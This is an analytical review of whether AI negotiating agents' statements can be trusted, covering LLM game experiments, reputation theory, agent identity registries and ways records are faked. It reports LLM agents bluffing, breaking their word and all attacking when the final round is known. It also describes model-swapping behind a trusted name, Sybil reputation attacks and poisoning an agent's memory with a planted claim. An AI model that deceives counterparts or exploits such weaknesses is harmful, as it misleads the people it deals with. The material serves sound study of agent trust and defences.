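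### Messages that mattered before anyone read them

Other experimenters measured how a communication channel changes behaviour, without checking whether each message was true. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had pairs of agents play a security dilemma. In each period both chose whether to attack, and the game ended as soon as either did. The players were GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, and versions of Claude Sonnet and Gemini. Without communication, 65% of 80 games ended in war, compared with 42.5% when the agents could post public messages.

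Reading each other's messages cannot explain why the agents fought fewer wars when they could communicate. Many messages proposed rules or pledged restraint, but the agents could read them only from the second period on, and the entire difference of 18 wars arose in the first. Of the 52 wars without communication, 51 began in that period, compared with 33 of the 34 wars with it. The cause must have been the knowledge that a channel existed, the act of preparing a message, or the wording of the prompt that described the channel.

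When agents had a channel, wars in which both sides attacked fell from 27 to 7, while wars in which one side attacked a peaceful partner went from 25 to 27. More agents held back, but those that did could still be attacked.

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, let each agent read its partner's message before acting. They tested four small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2) in four games, each with six framings such as business or international relations. Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Messages made play significantly steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing. They made it less steady in five, all with a social or team framing.

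An agent that acts steadily isn't necessarily honest, since it can break its word every round by taking the same action. Qwen's behavior without messages was also odd, since it switched actions 99.8% of the time in a game where one action is best whatever the partner does. To find out what the messages contributed, Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games and swapped the latest message for unrelated text. For Qwen, the real message made the next choices steadier by about 13 percentage points, and the unrelated text by about 7. For Falcon, the two effects were about equal, at 4.4 and 4.8 points. At least some of the effect therefore came from having any text at all.

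### Reports of private information

The experiments differ in what the messages were about, who chose them, and whether anyone could read them in time:

| Experiment | Subject of the message | Who chose it | Could the other side read it before acting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Next action, and conditional threats | The model | No, only a turn later |
| Shi and colleagues, single games | Next action | The experimenters | No other agent was playing |
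| Shi and colleagues, repeated games | Next action | The model | Yes |
| Chupilkin | Anything, often intentions | The model | No, only a period later |
| Lorè and colleagues | Anything, in one sentence | The model | Yes |
| Hasani Balyani and colleagues | A secret number | The model | Yes |

Only the last of these gave the speaker a fact that the listener lacked. The models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues put in the position of Crawford and Sobel's biased adviser mostly reported the secret number plus their bias, which was informative but not exactly honest. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports came within 0.002 of that sum, and this figure includes reports from prompts that stressed accuracy and honesty. Emphasizing honesty instead of payoffs barely changed how much the messages revealed.

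A purely self-interested adviser could have done the same. If the listener takes the reported number literally, the adviser gets exactly the action it wants by adding its bias. If the listener has learned to subtract the bias, the adviser loses the square of the bias, which is 0.0144 when the bias is 0.12. It would have lost more, about 0.050, with the two vague intervals of Crawford and Sobel's equilibrium. Hasani Balyani and colleagues accept that openness gave the higher payoff in their set-up, and that their results don't show what the models would do where vagueness gives the higher payoff.

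None of these experiments gave an agent private information about its own strength or cost of fighting. Payne's players learned about each other's forces from an intelligence briefing, and Chupilkin lists such private information as a subject for future work. An experimenter could easily build a test from the earlier example, in which A can offer 10 or 40. The experimenter would tell only B whether its war cost is 10 or 40, let B send A a message, and see whether A's offer depends on the message. In a single crisis, a rational A should ignore it. If A's offer did depend on it, we would want to know whether irresolute Bs had refrained from claiming resolve or whether A was gullible.

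### Incentives or training

An agent may keep its word because honesty earns it a higher payoff or because its training made it inclined to be honest. Comparing different models in the same game helps to separate these explanations, since the payoffs are identical. In Chupilkin's basic game, Claude Sonnet never went to war in 20 games, while GPT-5 did so in 19 out of 20, so the models must have had different tendencies. Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards answers people approve of, but notes that outsiders cannot confirm this.

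Such a tendency may not hold in the same model when the situation changes. Chupilkin stopped every game after ten periods at most but usually didn't tell the agents. When he told them there were exactly ten, all 80 games ended in war, including the 20 between copies of Claude Sonnet. Some agents explained that attacking in the last period was bound to benefit them and reasoned backwards from there, as in the earlier argument about a known final dispute.

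The clearest sign of a disposition towards honesty is that the Claude and GPT-5.2 diners went from lying to telling the truth. They gained nothing by it, because their announcements had no influence on what anyone ordered. A slight dislike of lying, of the kind that Kartik models, would be enough to produce this change, but not to make a warning credible in a crisis. The agents may also have had stronger inclinations towards honesty that the instructions concealed, because the prompt in both of Shi and colleagues' studies told them to maximise their own outcome. Those results show how models behave when their principal asks them to seek an advantage, and a principal could equally ask them to be honest.

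### What a counterpart would need to know

The buyer's agent in the earlier example announces that its client will walk away from any price above $400. To judge that claim from experiments like these, the listener would want to know which model is speaking, what the client has told it to do, and whether it expects to deal with the listener again. The listener would also want figures for similar claims at similar stakes. The 1,000 announcements that Claude Opus 4.6 kept in the Weakest Link game would be strong evidence about its behavior in another such game, but a poor guide to the Volunteer's Dilemma, where the same model broke its word more than half the time.

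The client's instructions are the hardest of these to learn, because the client has a strong reason to keep them private. Training a model to be honest would solve this problem only if the model stayed honest under any instructions a client might write. To be confident of that, the listener would need to see the model refuse to lie for clients who would gain from a lie, and none of these experiments tested this directly.

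A listener that knows exactly which model it is dealing with can run its own copy through thousands of simulated negotiations, with many different instructions, and count how often the copy's claims are false. No diplomat could do this with Khrushchev. But the count would cover only the situations the listener thought to include. For example, someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in Payne's open-ended crises would have wrongly expected restraint from it in the final turn before a deadline.

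## What must persist for an AI agent to hold a reputation

Suppose a seller has negotiated fifty times with the same buyer's agent and has never caught it in a lie. Then the company that runs the agent replaces the underlying model. The agent keeps its name, client and instructions, and it says again that its client will walk away from any price above $400. Should the seller count the earlier negotiations in the agent's favour?

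A record of honesty helps a listener because it is evidence of how the speaker tends to behave, and because the speaker would lose something by spoiling it. A government decides what to say and also suffers when nobody believes it. An AI agent's software largely determines how it tends to behave, but its client or maker bears the loss. States face this problem only in a mild form, when their leaders change.

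### What the record could describe

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, separate the identity of a model, of a configured agent, of a running process, and of the authority that an agent receives from a person or organisation. A record of honesty could attach to roughly the same four things:

| Carrier | What it is | Past honesty is good evidence as long as | A caught lie hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
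| Weights | The numbers a model learned in training, the same in every copy | Instructions and stakes stay similar | The developer and everyone who uses the model |
| Deployment | Weights plus instructions and tools, usually under one name | Nobody changes the weights or the instructions | Whoever owns the name |
| Instance | One running copy with its own memory | The memory survives | Nobody, if the client can simply start another |
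| Principal | The person or organisation the agent acts for | It keeps wanting its agents to be honest | The principal |

After an unannounced update to the weights, the fifty negotiations are weaker evidence, because none of them involved the new weights. The client still loses if sellers stop believing its agent, but it can't correct a change it doesn't know about. Sellers could keep a separate record for each version of the weights, but then the agent would have no record after each update. *How to Count AIs* (2026) imagines an agent that gradually acquires new weights, a new prompt and new conversations. Nothing in the software marks when it becomes a different agent, so whoever keeps the record has to choose that point.

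An update can also serve as an excuse. A client whose agent is caught lying can announce that it has switched models, much as citizens can replace a leader caught bluffing. If sellers accept this excuse, the client's only penalty for lying is having to switch models.

Suppose a thousand copies of an agent negotiate under one name. If they have the same weights and instructions, evidence about one is evidence about all of them. If they all work for one client, that client has a lot to lose, because one caught lie can damage a thousand negotiations. The copies may instead work for a thousand customers of one vendor. If a caught lie then costs each customer 0.001 in later business, the total loss is 1, but the customer whose agent lied loses only 0.001 and keeps whatever it gained by lying. The vendor is the one with a reason to prevent the lie, but it may not control what its customers tell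 their agents.

*How to Count AIs* points out that someone who copies an agent can copy only its weights, or its prompt as well, or its whole conversation so far. A copy of the weights inherits the agent's tendencies, but it has no record of the agent's promises unless the conversation is copied too. If two copies include the conversation, it is unclear which has to keep the promises.

The same model weights may also serve two rivals, such as a buyer and a seller negotiating with each other. If reputation attaches to the weights, both agents share one record, and a lie by the buyer's agent makes the seller's agent less credible too. The buyer then has little reason to protect the record, although the developer does, since customers may abandon a model that nobody believes. The shared record is still some evidence of how the model behaves, but the two clients may have given it very different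 instructions, so listeners need separate records for the clients or their deployments.

A client may erase an instance's memory between negotiations. A general tendency to tell the truth should survive this, since the weights and instructions are the same. But the instance can't deliberately keep a promise it no longer knows about. It also has no reputation of its own to protect, though the client does, as long as sellers remember the client's name.

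### The listener's memory and the speaker's

Punishing a bluff depends on the listener's memory. In Sartori's model, A has to know whether it caught B bluffing in either of the last two disputes. Erasing B's memory would not restore B's credibility, because A would still remember the bluff.

A speaker needs memory to act consistently with what it has said. An agent can't knowingly carry out last month's threat unless it knows it made that threat. It should also know whether others currently believe it, because in the earlier example, B fights over fewer issues when it is disbelieved than when it has a reputation to protect. Otsuka and colleagues note that agents can lack lasting memory by default. A log of past statements would fill this gap, and a counterpart could help by returning a signed copy of each promise.

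Forgetting does less harm to truthful reports than to promises. If a seller asks twice for the client's limit, an agent that reports the figure in its instructions will give the same answer both times, even if it has forgotten the first. An agent that invents a limit may forget it and give a different one the second time.

But the client controls what the agent knows. A client willing to pay $500 can tell a new instance that the limit is $400, and the agent will pass on the false figure in good faith. This misleads the seller even if the model has never said anything it believed to be false. Before trusting the figure, the seller needs to know whether both the client and the model are honest.

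### Better evidence than diplomats have

Software can log everything an agent says and does, while a foreign ministry has to rely on cables and recollections. But even a complete log won't reveal a bluff that nobody challenged. If the seller believes the $400 claim and agrees to $390, nothing in their exchange shows that the client would have paid $500.

Sellers can also pool their records of negotiations with different copies of an agent. If they find no broken promises in 50 negotiations, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate of broken promises is below about 6%. If a thousand copies each complete ten negotiations without breaking a promise, that limit falls to about 0.03%. States face too few crises to provide that much evidence.

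These figures apply only to negotiations similar to those in the record, and a model that is honest in one kind of game may not be honest in another. Ten thousand kept promises about small purchases are weak evidence that a model will keep a promise about a large one, where every copy may give in to the same temptation. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* that a single overall score lets an agent earn trust in one field and misuse it in another. They propose separate reputations for separate topics, which would make each record shorter.

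Finally, a seller can test its own copy of the model, but it can't learn from those tests which instructions the client gave or how much the client can afford.

### Why newcomers have to pay

Even an excellent record deters lying only if the speaker can't easily abandon it. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses this problem, known as whitewashing.

In their model, many players pair off at random in every period. Each player in a pair earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 2 and the other loses 1. Players can see the full record of a partner's current name, but they can't tell whether a new name belongs to a new person. In each period, some players leave and others take their places.

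Everyone can cooperate when names are permanent, because future partners will punish anyone who cheats. But if players can change names freely, a player can cheat, gain 1, and come back under a new name. The cheater then escapes punishment if newcomers are treated as well as established players.

In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players who sometimes cheat them. Suppose a tenth of the players leave after each period. Someone who cheats now gains 1 and has a 90% chance of still being there next period, so to deter cheating, starting again as a newcomer must lower their payoff by at least 1/0.9, or about 1.11. To impose that loss, established players have to cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings. The dues reduce the players' total payoff by about 5% compared with everyone always cooperating.

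Distrusting newcomers only after an established player has cheated would spare them when everyone behaves. But in a large population somebody cheats in almost every period, because people make mistakes and a few enjoy causing trouble. Friedman and Resnick prove that if there is a small chance of mistakes, no equilibrium does appreciably better than one with dues, in which every newcomer is distrusted at first. Honest newcomers are therefore treated with suspicion because anyone can change names.

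In practice, dues can be fairly mild. Friedman and Resnick mention that an eBay seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but send goods to an established buyer at once. For an agent that makes threats, the dues would be a period in which nobody believes it. In the earlier example of Sartori's model, A ignores a proven bluffer for two disputes, and the bluffer loses 0.2 as a result. If agents can change names freely, A has to ignore newcomers for two disputes as well, and an honest newcomer loses the same 0.2.

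### The price of a new name

A speaker caught lying can accept the punishment or start again under another name, and it will choose whichever harms it less. So no punishment can harm it more than starting again would. The losses from starting again include fees, the work of setting up, and any business lost while others distrust the newcomer.

Suppose an issue is worth 0.4 to B and A challenges a threat 50% of the time. A bluff then gains B 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If B loses 0.1 in total by starting again under a new name, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so B bluffs. B would still bluff even if A refused to believe the old name for a hundred disputes.

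B will be deterred from this bluff only if it would lose at least 0.4 from a fresh start, or at least 1.2 if A challenged only a quarter of threats. If B would lose 0.1 and A challenges half of threats, B is honest only about issues worth 0.1 or less.

An entry fee would make a fresh start more expensive, but it affects rich and poor differently. If money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones, a fee that deters the rich must be a hundred times higher than one that deters the poor. A fee large enough to keep a multinational's agents honest could therefore keep a small shop from joining.

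A deposit is easier on honest speakers, because they get it back. If B deposits 0.3 and forfeits it when caught bluffing, a fresh start at 0.1 brings the total loss to 0.4, which is just enough. The threat is then no longer pure cheap talk, since a liar expects to lose more by making it than an honest speaker does. Friedman and Resnick note that a central authority must also decide when to seize the deposit. Such an authority can easily see whether B backed down, but would find it much harder to establish that a client who paid $390 had been willing to pay $500.

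### When a good name is worth more spent

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that may gain by abandoning a good record, whereas the speaker so far has only wanted to escape a bad one. The agent's reputation has a *level* *F*, which measures how favourably others rate it, and a *maturity* *M*, which measures how much recent evidence supports the rating. Both run from 0 to 1. Together they determine how much business clients entrust to the agent. In the paper's numerical examples this is √(*FM*), so an agent with a perfect rating but a maturity of only 0.04 gets a fifth of the maximum business.

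In each period the agent chooses whether to continue honestly or cash out. If it continues, it earns a fee on its business and decides how much to spend on quality, which improves its future rating. If it cashes out, it steals part of what clients have entrusted to it, pays a reset cost and starts again with almost no reputation.

In the main numerical example, the fee is 0.06 per unit of business, the agent can steal 0.70 per unit, and the reset cost is 0.05. Suppose the agent values income in the next period at 0.9 of income now, and reputations change so slowly that we can treat them as fixed. Continuing honestly is then worth 0.06/(1 − 0.9) = 0.60 per unit, which is 0.10 less than stealing. If the agent has little business, the extra gain from stealing is less than the reset cost. But Gatta and colleagues' formulas imply that the agent should steal and reset once its business exceeds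 about 45% of the maximum, so it becomes less trustworthy when its reputation brings in that much business.

This reverses if the agent is more patient. If it values a unit of income next period at 0.95 of a unit now, honest business is worth 1.20 per unit, and the agent never cashes out. Gatta and colleagues link patience to how often clients arrive, so a busy agent has more reason to be honest than one that gets a large job once a year.

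They also find that the temptation to whitewash, or drop a damaged name for a new one, depends on how others treat the agent under its old name. If they average one theft into a long record, an agent rated 0.9 might fall only to 0.81 and keep its maturity. Forcing it to start again under a new name would then be the harsher punishment. So whitewashing is a problem only where listeners severely punish an agent under its old name, as A does in Sartori's model after catching a single bluff.

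Gatta and colleagues add a deposit, or *stake*, proportional to the agent's business, which the agent forfeits if it steals. If the stake is 0.10 per unit and locking it up costs the agent 3% of its value each period, stealing now brings 0.60 per unit and honesty 0.57. Even at the maximum amount of business, the extra 0.03 per unit doesn't cover the reset cost, so the agent stays honest. But the stake also makes honest work less profitable, and in the model an agent with a larger stake spends less on quality.

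Clients in this model look only at the agent's record. A rational client would realise that an agent gains by stealing once it has more than 45% of the maximum business, and would entrust it with less. The calculation is therefore more convincing as a warning to clients who rely on ratings than as a forecast of what well-informed clients would allow. The same warning applies to a listener who believes increasingly large claims because the smaller ones were true.

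### What identity schemes establish

Developers are building identity systems for agents that deal with strangers. A prominent one, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), is a proposal for the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that no single organisation controls. It sets out separate registries for agents' identities, client feedback and independent checks of the agents' work. The identity and feedback registries have been running since January 2026.

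*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports about 173,000 agents registered on three blockchains by 13 May 2026. Depending on the blockchain, only 3% to 15% of agents had both a valid description and a declared service. The registry of independent checks was not yet operating on any of the three. When an agent was registered on more than one blockchain, its scores on them were not significantly correlated, so a good record on one was little guide to its standing on another.

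In October 2026, *AgentValve* (2026) still described ERC-8004 as a proposed standard, but that status is little indication of how widely people use it. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2 of 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI agents had become final, though many draft standards are already in use.

An ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can sell or give away. The registry shows which account controls the token now, but it doesn't identify the person behind the account or stop that person from registering again. Gatta and colleagues call this a protocol identity, as opposed to an economic one. In the *ERC-8004* discussion on the Ethereum Magicians forum, a developer objected that the language model isn't part of the agent's signature either. The owner can therefore change the model and keep the record. The *ERC-8004* specification also warns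 that it can't guarantee that an agent's advertised capabilities work, so an entry claiming a capability is cheap talk unless someone checks it.

Other schemes answer different questions:

| Scheme | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate for a running process | Which program is running, and where | What the program will do next |
| Fingerprint of the weights | Which model the agent is supposed to use | Whether it really uses that model, and with what instructions |
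| Delegation credential | Who authorised the agent, and for what | Whether that person or organisation is honest |

A delegation credential comes closest to identifying who will lose from a lie, because it links the agent to a principal. Otsuka and colleagues report that the main existing standard, OAuth 2.0, handles a single handover of authority well but not a chain of them, as when one agent passes work to another, which passes it on again. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that agents can create further agents without registering them or recording the legal authority under which each one acts. Many organisations don't distinguish among the agents they already have. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys.

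Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose combining a fingerprint of the model, measurements of its behaviour, cryptographic keys and a link to a responsible human. This would cover more of the hard cases than any one credential. But the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to know whether identity frameworks for agents would work at scale, and Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no existing standard covered an agent's full lifecycle. They also found that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents, so even a clear link to a principal may not settle who is liable for an agent's lie.

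A record can be tied to a principal without revealing who the principal is. Friedman and Resnick suggest "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers, which an intermediary issues only once to each person for a given market or forum. They compare the method to a sealed envelope. The applicant puts a new name inside with a sheet of carbon paper and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that this person hasn't applied before, then signs the envelope without opening it, and the carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the name. Encryption can do the same electronically. Others can then see that the holder has only one such name, and can distrust anyone who doesn't have one.

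For AI agents, the intermediary would have to issue only one identifier to each principal, because a principal can create any number of agents. A company could still get another identifier by setting up a subsidiary. The most the company could lose by abandoning its old identifier would then be the cost of setting up a subsidiary and building the subsidiary's reputation.

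## How a record of honesty can be faked or spent

A speaker that can't easily replace its name is harmed by any lie that listeners catch. But it can still tell the truth only until a lie would gain it more than keeping its good name. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel 1985) models a listener who must decide whether to trust a speaker whose motives are uncertain. The speaker may be a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The listener can judge only by conduct, so an enemy has reason to act like a friend for a while and then "cash in" by deceiving the listener.

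### Honest until it matters

Suppose A and B face three minor disputes and then a major one. A thinks there is a 0.8 chance that B is a friend, who always tells the truth. If B is an enemy, it gains 1 by deceiving A in a minor dispute, 10 by deceiving A in the major one, and nothing by telling the truth. After each dispute, A finds out whether B lied, and if B did, A never believes it again. B values a gain in the next dispute at 0.9 times the same gain now.

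An enemy can therefore profit from only one lie, and it does best to wait. Lying in the first dispute would gain it 1 and forfeit a later lie worth 10 × 0.9³, or about 7.3. In the third dispute it would forfeit 9. So an enemy tells the truth three times, just as a friend does, and A's belief that B is a friend becomes

(0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.8

A has learned nothing from B's perfect record of honesty. If A believes B in the major dispute, it has a one-in-five chance of being deceived, the same as if they had no history.

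An enemy can't wait as safely if A's original belief about B isn't enough for A to trust B with something important. In an example from *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg 1987), a board fills a post for five terms. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 to the board in each term. A more gifted candidate is worth 1 when following the board's policy and 0 otherwise, but the board thinks there is only a one-in-three chance that this candidate shares its aims. If it were filling the post for only one term, the board would choose the safe candidate.

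With five terms, the board hires the gifted candidate, who follows its policy for the first three terms whatever their real aims. So the board's belief that the candidate is reliable stays at one third, which is too low for it to rehire them for the last term, when a candidate with other aims is certain to act on them. In the fourth term, such a candidate therefore acts on those aims half the time. If the board sees good behaviour for a fourth term, its belief rises only to (1/3) / (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 1/2, which is just enough to make it willing to rehire.

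The board still benefits, expecting 4.17 over the five terms. It would expect only 3.33 if it could learn the candidate's aims at the start, because it would lose the good behaviour of a candidate trying to hide them. A concern for reputation can make a speaker honest for a long time without showing the listener what kind of speaker it is.

### Records that contain a temptation

A can learn about B only from a dispute in which an enemy might have lied. Suppose a lie in the third dispute had been worth 12. An enemy would have lied, preferring 12 at once to 9 later, so if B told the truth, it must be a friend. To get this evidence, A has to accept a one-in-five risk of being deceived in the third dispute.

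In general, a truthful statement multiplies the odds that B is a friend by 1/*t*, where *t* is the probability that an enemy would have told the truth too. Three truthful statements can therefore mean very different things:

| What an enemy would have done in the three disputes | A's belief that B is a friend |
|---|---|
| Told the truth every time | 0.80 |
| Lied half the time in one of them | 0.89 |
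| Lied half the time in each | 0.97 |
| Certainly lied in one of them | 1.00 |

The early record in this example is uninformative because the stakes jump from 1 to 10. An enemy waits to lie only if the next lie is worth at least 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times the present one. If the stakes never rose by more than about 11% from one dispute to the next, an enemy would lie in the first dispute, however small the stakes.

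*Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) finds a similar pattern when the listener has the hidden motive, such as a retailer who asks a manufacturer for advice and may misuse it. In the paper's example, the listener is biased with probability 0.9, and the stakes quadruple each round for ten rounds. The listener's reputation for being unbiased stays at 10% through six rounds without misusing the advice. If the good conduct continues, it rises to 50% by the last round, because a biased listener would sometimes misuse the advice in rounds seven to nine. The stakes in the first six rounds could be zero without changing what anyone learns.

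An enemy also can't save its lie for the major dispute if it can't recognise that dispute. Suppose each dispute has a one-in-four chance of being major, and B finds out only after speaking. A lie is then worth 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 1 = 3.25 on average in every dispute. Waiting reduces this to 2.9, so an enemy lies at once, and one truthful statement shows that B is a friend. But an enemy that can see how much the current dispute matters will tell the truth in minor disputes and lie in the first major one, even if it doesn't know what disputes are coming.

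A listener could therefore weight each entry in a record by how much the speaker would have gained by lying. This would correct for a speaker like the Claude model in Payne's games, whose signals were much more reliable at low levels of escalation than at high ones. But the listener often doesn't know how large that gain was, because it depends on the speaker's private information. A seller, for example, can't tell how much a buyer's client stood to save. Accomplices can also stage large deals with each other to create entries that seem to deserve a high weight, and the next dispute may be bigger than any in the record.

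So far A has always recognised a lie afterwards. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to speakers whose information is imperfect, such as financial gurus. A false statement may then be an honest mistake, so an opportunist can deceive people repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

Suppose a friend is wrong 10% of the time and an enemy 50% of the time. One false statement lowers A's belief that B is a friend from 0.8 to 0.44, and three true ones then raise it to 0.82. Honest error is an especially plausible excuse for false claims about capability. A government that overstated its army's readiness may have believed its own generals, but it can't so easily say that it was mistaken about its willingness to fight.

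### References from invented witnesses

Sobel's enemy has to tell the truth for a while. Software can make that unnecessary, because one actor can pose as many independent ones that vouch for each other, which is called a *Sybil attack*. Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can register valid identities and copy models at negligible cost. Each identity may pass every check on its own, because the deception is in hiding that they all have the same owner.

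A faked record can badly mislead a listener even if few speakers cheat. Suppose a seller thinks an unfamiliar agent is equally likely to be honest or dishonest. Genuine past counterparts give good references to honest agents 90% of the time and to dishonest agents 30% of the time. Each good reference then triples the odds that the agent is honest, and five in a row raise the seller's belief from 50% to 99.6%.

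If one dishonest agent in ten invents all its references, five good references raise the seller's belief that the agent is honest to only 85%, and ten raise it to only 78%. Ten are less convincing than five because an honest agent will probably have dealt with at least one dissatisfied counterpart by then, while a forger can make every reference good. If every dishonest agent forged its references, five good ones would lower the seller's belief to 37%.

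The obvious remedy is to tie each identity to a verified principal, so that the seller can count a hundred references from one company's agents as one. But this requires someone to verify identities. In *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, Prost (2026) recounts the computer scientist John Douceur's result that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, nobody can rule out Sybil attacks except under unrealistic assumptions. Agents on the open internet often have no such authority. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call these settings "open environments" and warn that the necessary controls are largely beyond the reach of the organisation deploying an agent. Even where an authority exists, verified principals can still trade favourable references.

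A listener can instead start from people it already trusts, count the references they give, then those given by the people they recommend, and so on. Prost cites Cheng and Friedman's proof that a scoring rule can resist Sybil attacks only if it treats participants differently, and that some such rules do. If only the pattern of references matters, an attacker can copy the whole pattern with invented accounts, and one of them will get the same score as the most trusted real participant. Starting from trusted people prevents this, but it leaves out honest newcomers whom none of them knows, and one careless recommendation can let in many invented accounts.

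Prost proposes scoring each participant on several measures and using the lowest score, so that inflating one measure doesn't help. In simulations with artificial data, this rule lowered the ranks of large networks of fake identities, but honest accounts' ranks also reflected the quality of their work less accurately.

### One credential, many agents

A record can also mislead when many agents earn it together. Suppose a hundred agents use the same credential, and 99 always tell the truth while one always lies. If they speak equally often, the record shows 99% honesty, which is accurate for an agent picked at random. But the owner may send the liar to the few negotiations where a lie would gain the most. The record is then wrong for those negotiations, and the owner can claim that a single agent malfunctioned.

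Giving every agent its own credential would expose the liar, but keeping track of them all is a large task. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies' systems, which outnumbered human ones by 144 to 1. They also point out that only tying identities to particular hardware can enforce one identity per instance. Separate credentials also let a dishonest owner vouch for itself under more names, so the listener still has to know which names belong to the same principal.

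### A different model behind a trusted name

Ramil and colleagues describe an operator who registers a valid identity, builds a high reputation with one model, and then secretly replaces that model with a malicious one. The operator is like Sobel's enemy, except that no single model has to be both patient and deceitful. The model that earned the reputation may be completely honest, and a listener who tests its own copy of that model will find nothing wrong.

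The listener needs to know which model is running now. Otsuka and colleagues note that a published description of a model doesn't show this, because nothing ties the description to the software that answers. A fingerprint of the weights doesn't show it either if the only assurance is an outside issuer's word, since someone who compromises the issuer can have a replacement approved. Ramil and colleagues therefore also compare the agent's behaviour with how its declared model normally behaves.

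This check works best against a replacement that imitates the original poorly. A replacement that behaves like the original in every minor negotiation and lies only in a major one will pass the check until the lie has succeeded. The check also has to allow for chance, because the same weights can give different answers to the same question. Even the original model will repeat a false limit if its client has supplied one.

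### False entries in the listener's memory

An AI agent that deals with many counterparts may store notes about them and reread the notes before the next negotiation. These notes then serve as its record of each counterpart's honesty, so anyone who can alter them can gain the agent's trust without earning it. For example, a speaker might send a document containing the sentence "all earlier commitments were honoured", which the agent's software stores as an established fact.

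A listener who applies Bayes' rule correctly may still reach a false conclusion if someone has falsified the record. In Fudenberg and colleagues' model, for instance, an honest type never breaks its word, so a speaker caught bluffing once can never regain credibility through good behaviour. Deleting the note about that bluff would restore it. A rival could also insert an invented bluff to discredit an honest speaker.

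If both parties sign each statement when it is made and keep copies, neither can later alter the record of what the other said. A log that nobody can rewrite also protects against deletion. But a signature on "our limit is $400" proves only that the agent made the claim, and a permanent log preserves false accounts along with true ones. Neither safeguard helps a listener that relies on its own summaries instead of checking the originals.

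### Whether longer memory helps

A speaker caught lying loses more when listeners remember the lie for longer. Suppose a speaker gains 0.15 per dispute from being believed and values each dispute at 0.9 of the one before. It loses about 0.26 if it is ignored for two disputes, as in Sartori's model, and 0.88 if it is ignored for ten. If a listener challenges half of all threats, the speaker would bluff only over issues worth more than this loss. Fudenberg and colleagues give a commercial example of the harm a broken promise can do. In the early 1990s, the investment bank First Boston failed to pay promised bonuses, and many of its key staff left, including more than a dozen managing directors.

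Those employees could go to a rival firm, but a listener with no alternative may find punishment harder to carry out. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies a speaker who is the listener's only source of information. After a lie, the listener is supposed to ignore the speaker, but this hurts both of them, so they would rather agree to start again. A speaker who expects forgiveness has less to fear from lying. If the two can always renegotiate, the listener does worse than it would if it were bound to carry out its threats. Remembering every lie doesn't solve this problem, because the listener can remember a lie and still agree to start again.

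A longer record of honesty can also make a lie more valuable to a deceiver. Suppose A trusts B with 20% more after each truthful statement, so that after ten statements a lie is worth about six times as much. If B is an enemy that values the next dispute at 0.8 of the present one, it will lie immediately, because waiting is worthwhile only if trust grows by more than 25%. If it values the next dispute at 0.9 of the present one, it will wait until the growth slows to below 11%. Increasing trust gradually therefore exposes impatient enemies early but leaves patient ones until later, when they can do the most damage. Pei (2023) finds that a speaker building a reputation prefers to imitate the types that most dislike lying, because listeners trust them most, and that the early sacrifices matter less to a patient speaker. A patient deceiver may still stay honest permanently if it gains enough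 from honest dealing, as the agent in Gatta and colleagues' model can.

Better records don't necessarily make speakers more honest, even when nobody trades a good record for a short-term gain. *Persuasion for the Long-Run* (Best and Quigley, 2016) gives the example of a construction firm that recommends projects to a series of mayors. One project in three is good, and a mayor approves a project if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. The firm would like to recommend every good project and half of the bad ones. Its recommendations would then be right exactly half the time, and mayors would approve two thirds of all projects instead of one third, but they would gain nothing on average.

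An ordinary record prevents this. When the firm recommends a bad project, later mayors can't tell whether it is lying only the permitted half of the time, so they have to punish it, which cancels the gain. But suppose the firm privately sees a coin toss before each recommendation, and everyone sees the coin after the mayor decides. The firm can then lie only on heads and later prove that it did so. Mayors no longer need to punish it, and a patient firm gets its two thirds. The more complete record lets the firm keep deceiving mayors, and all the benefit goes to the firm.

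A concern for reputation can make an honest speaker lie. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, considers an adviser who may share the listener's aims or may always push for the same policy. Suppose the listener thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the adviser is honest, and an honest adviser's information is right 90% of the time. If the adviser recommends the policy that a biased one would always recommend, and the advice turns out to be right, the listener's belief that the adviser is honest still falls from 0.80 to 0.78, because a biased adviser was certain to recommend it and an honest one might not have. Recommending the opposite would have raised the belief to 1.

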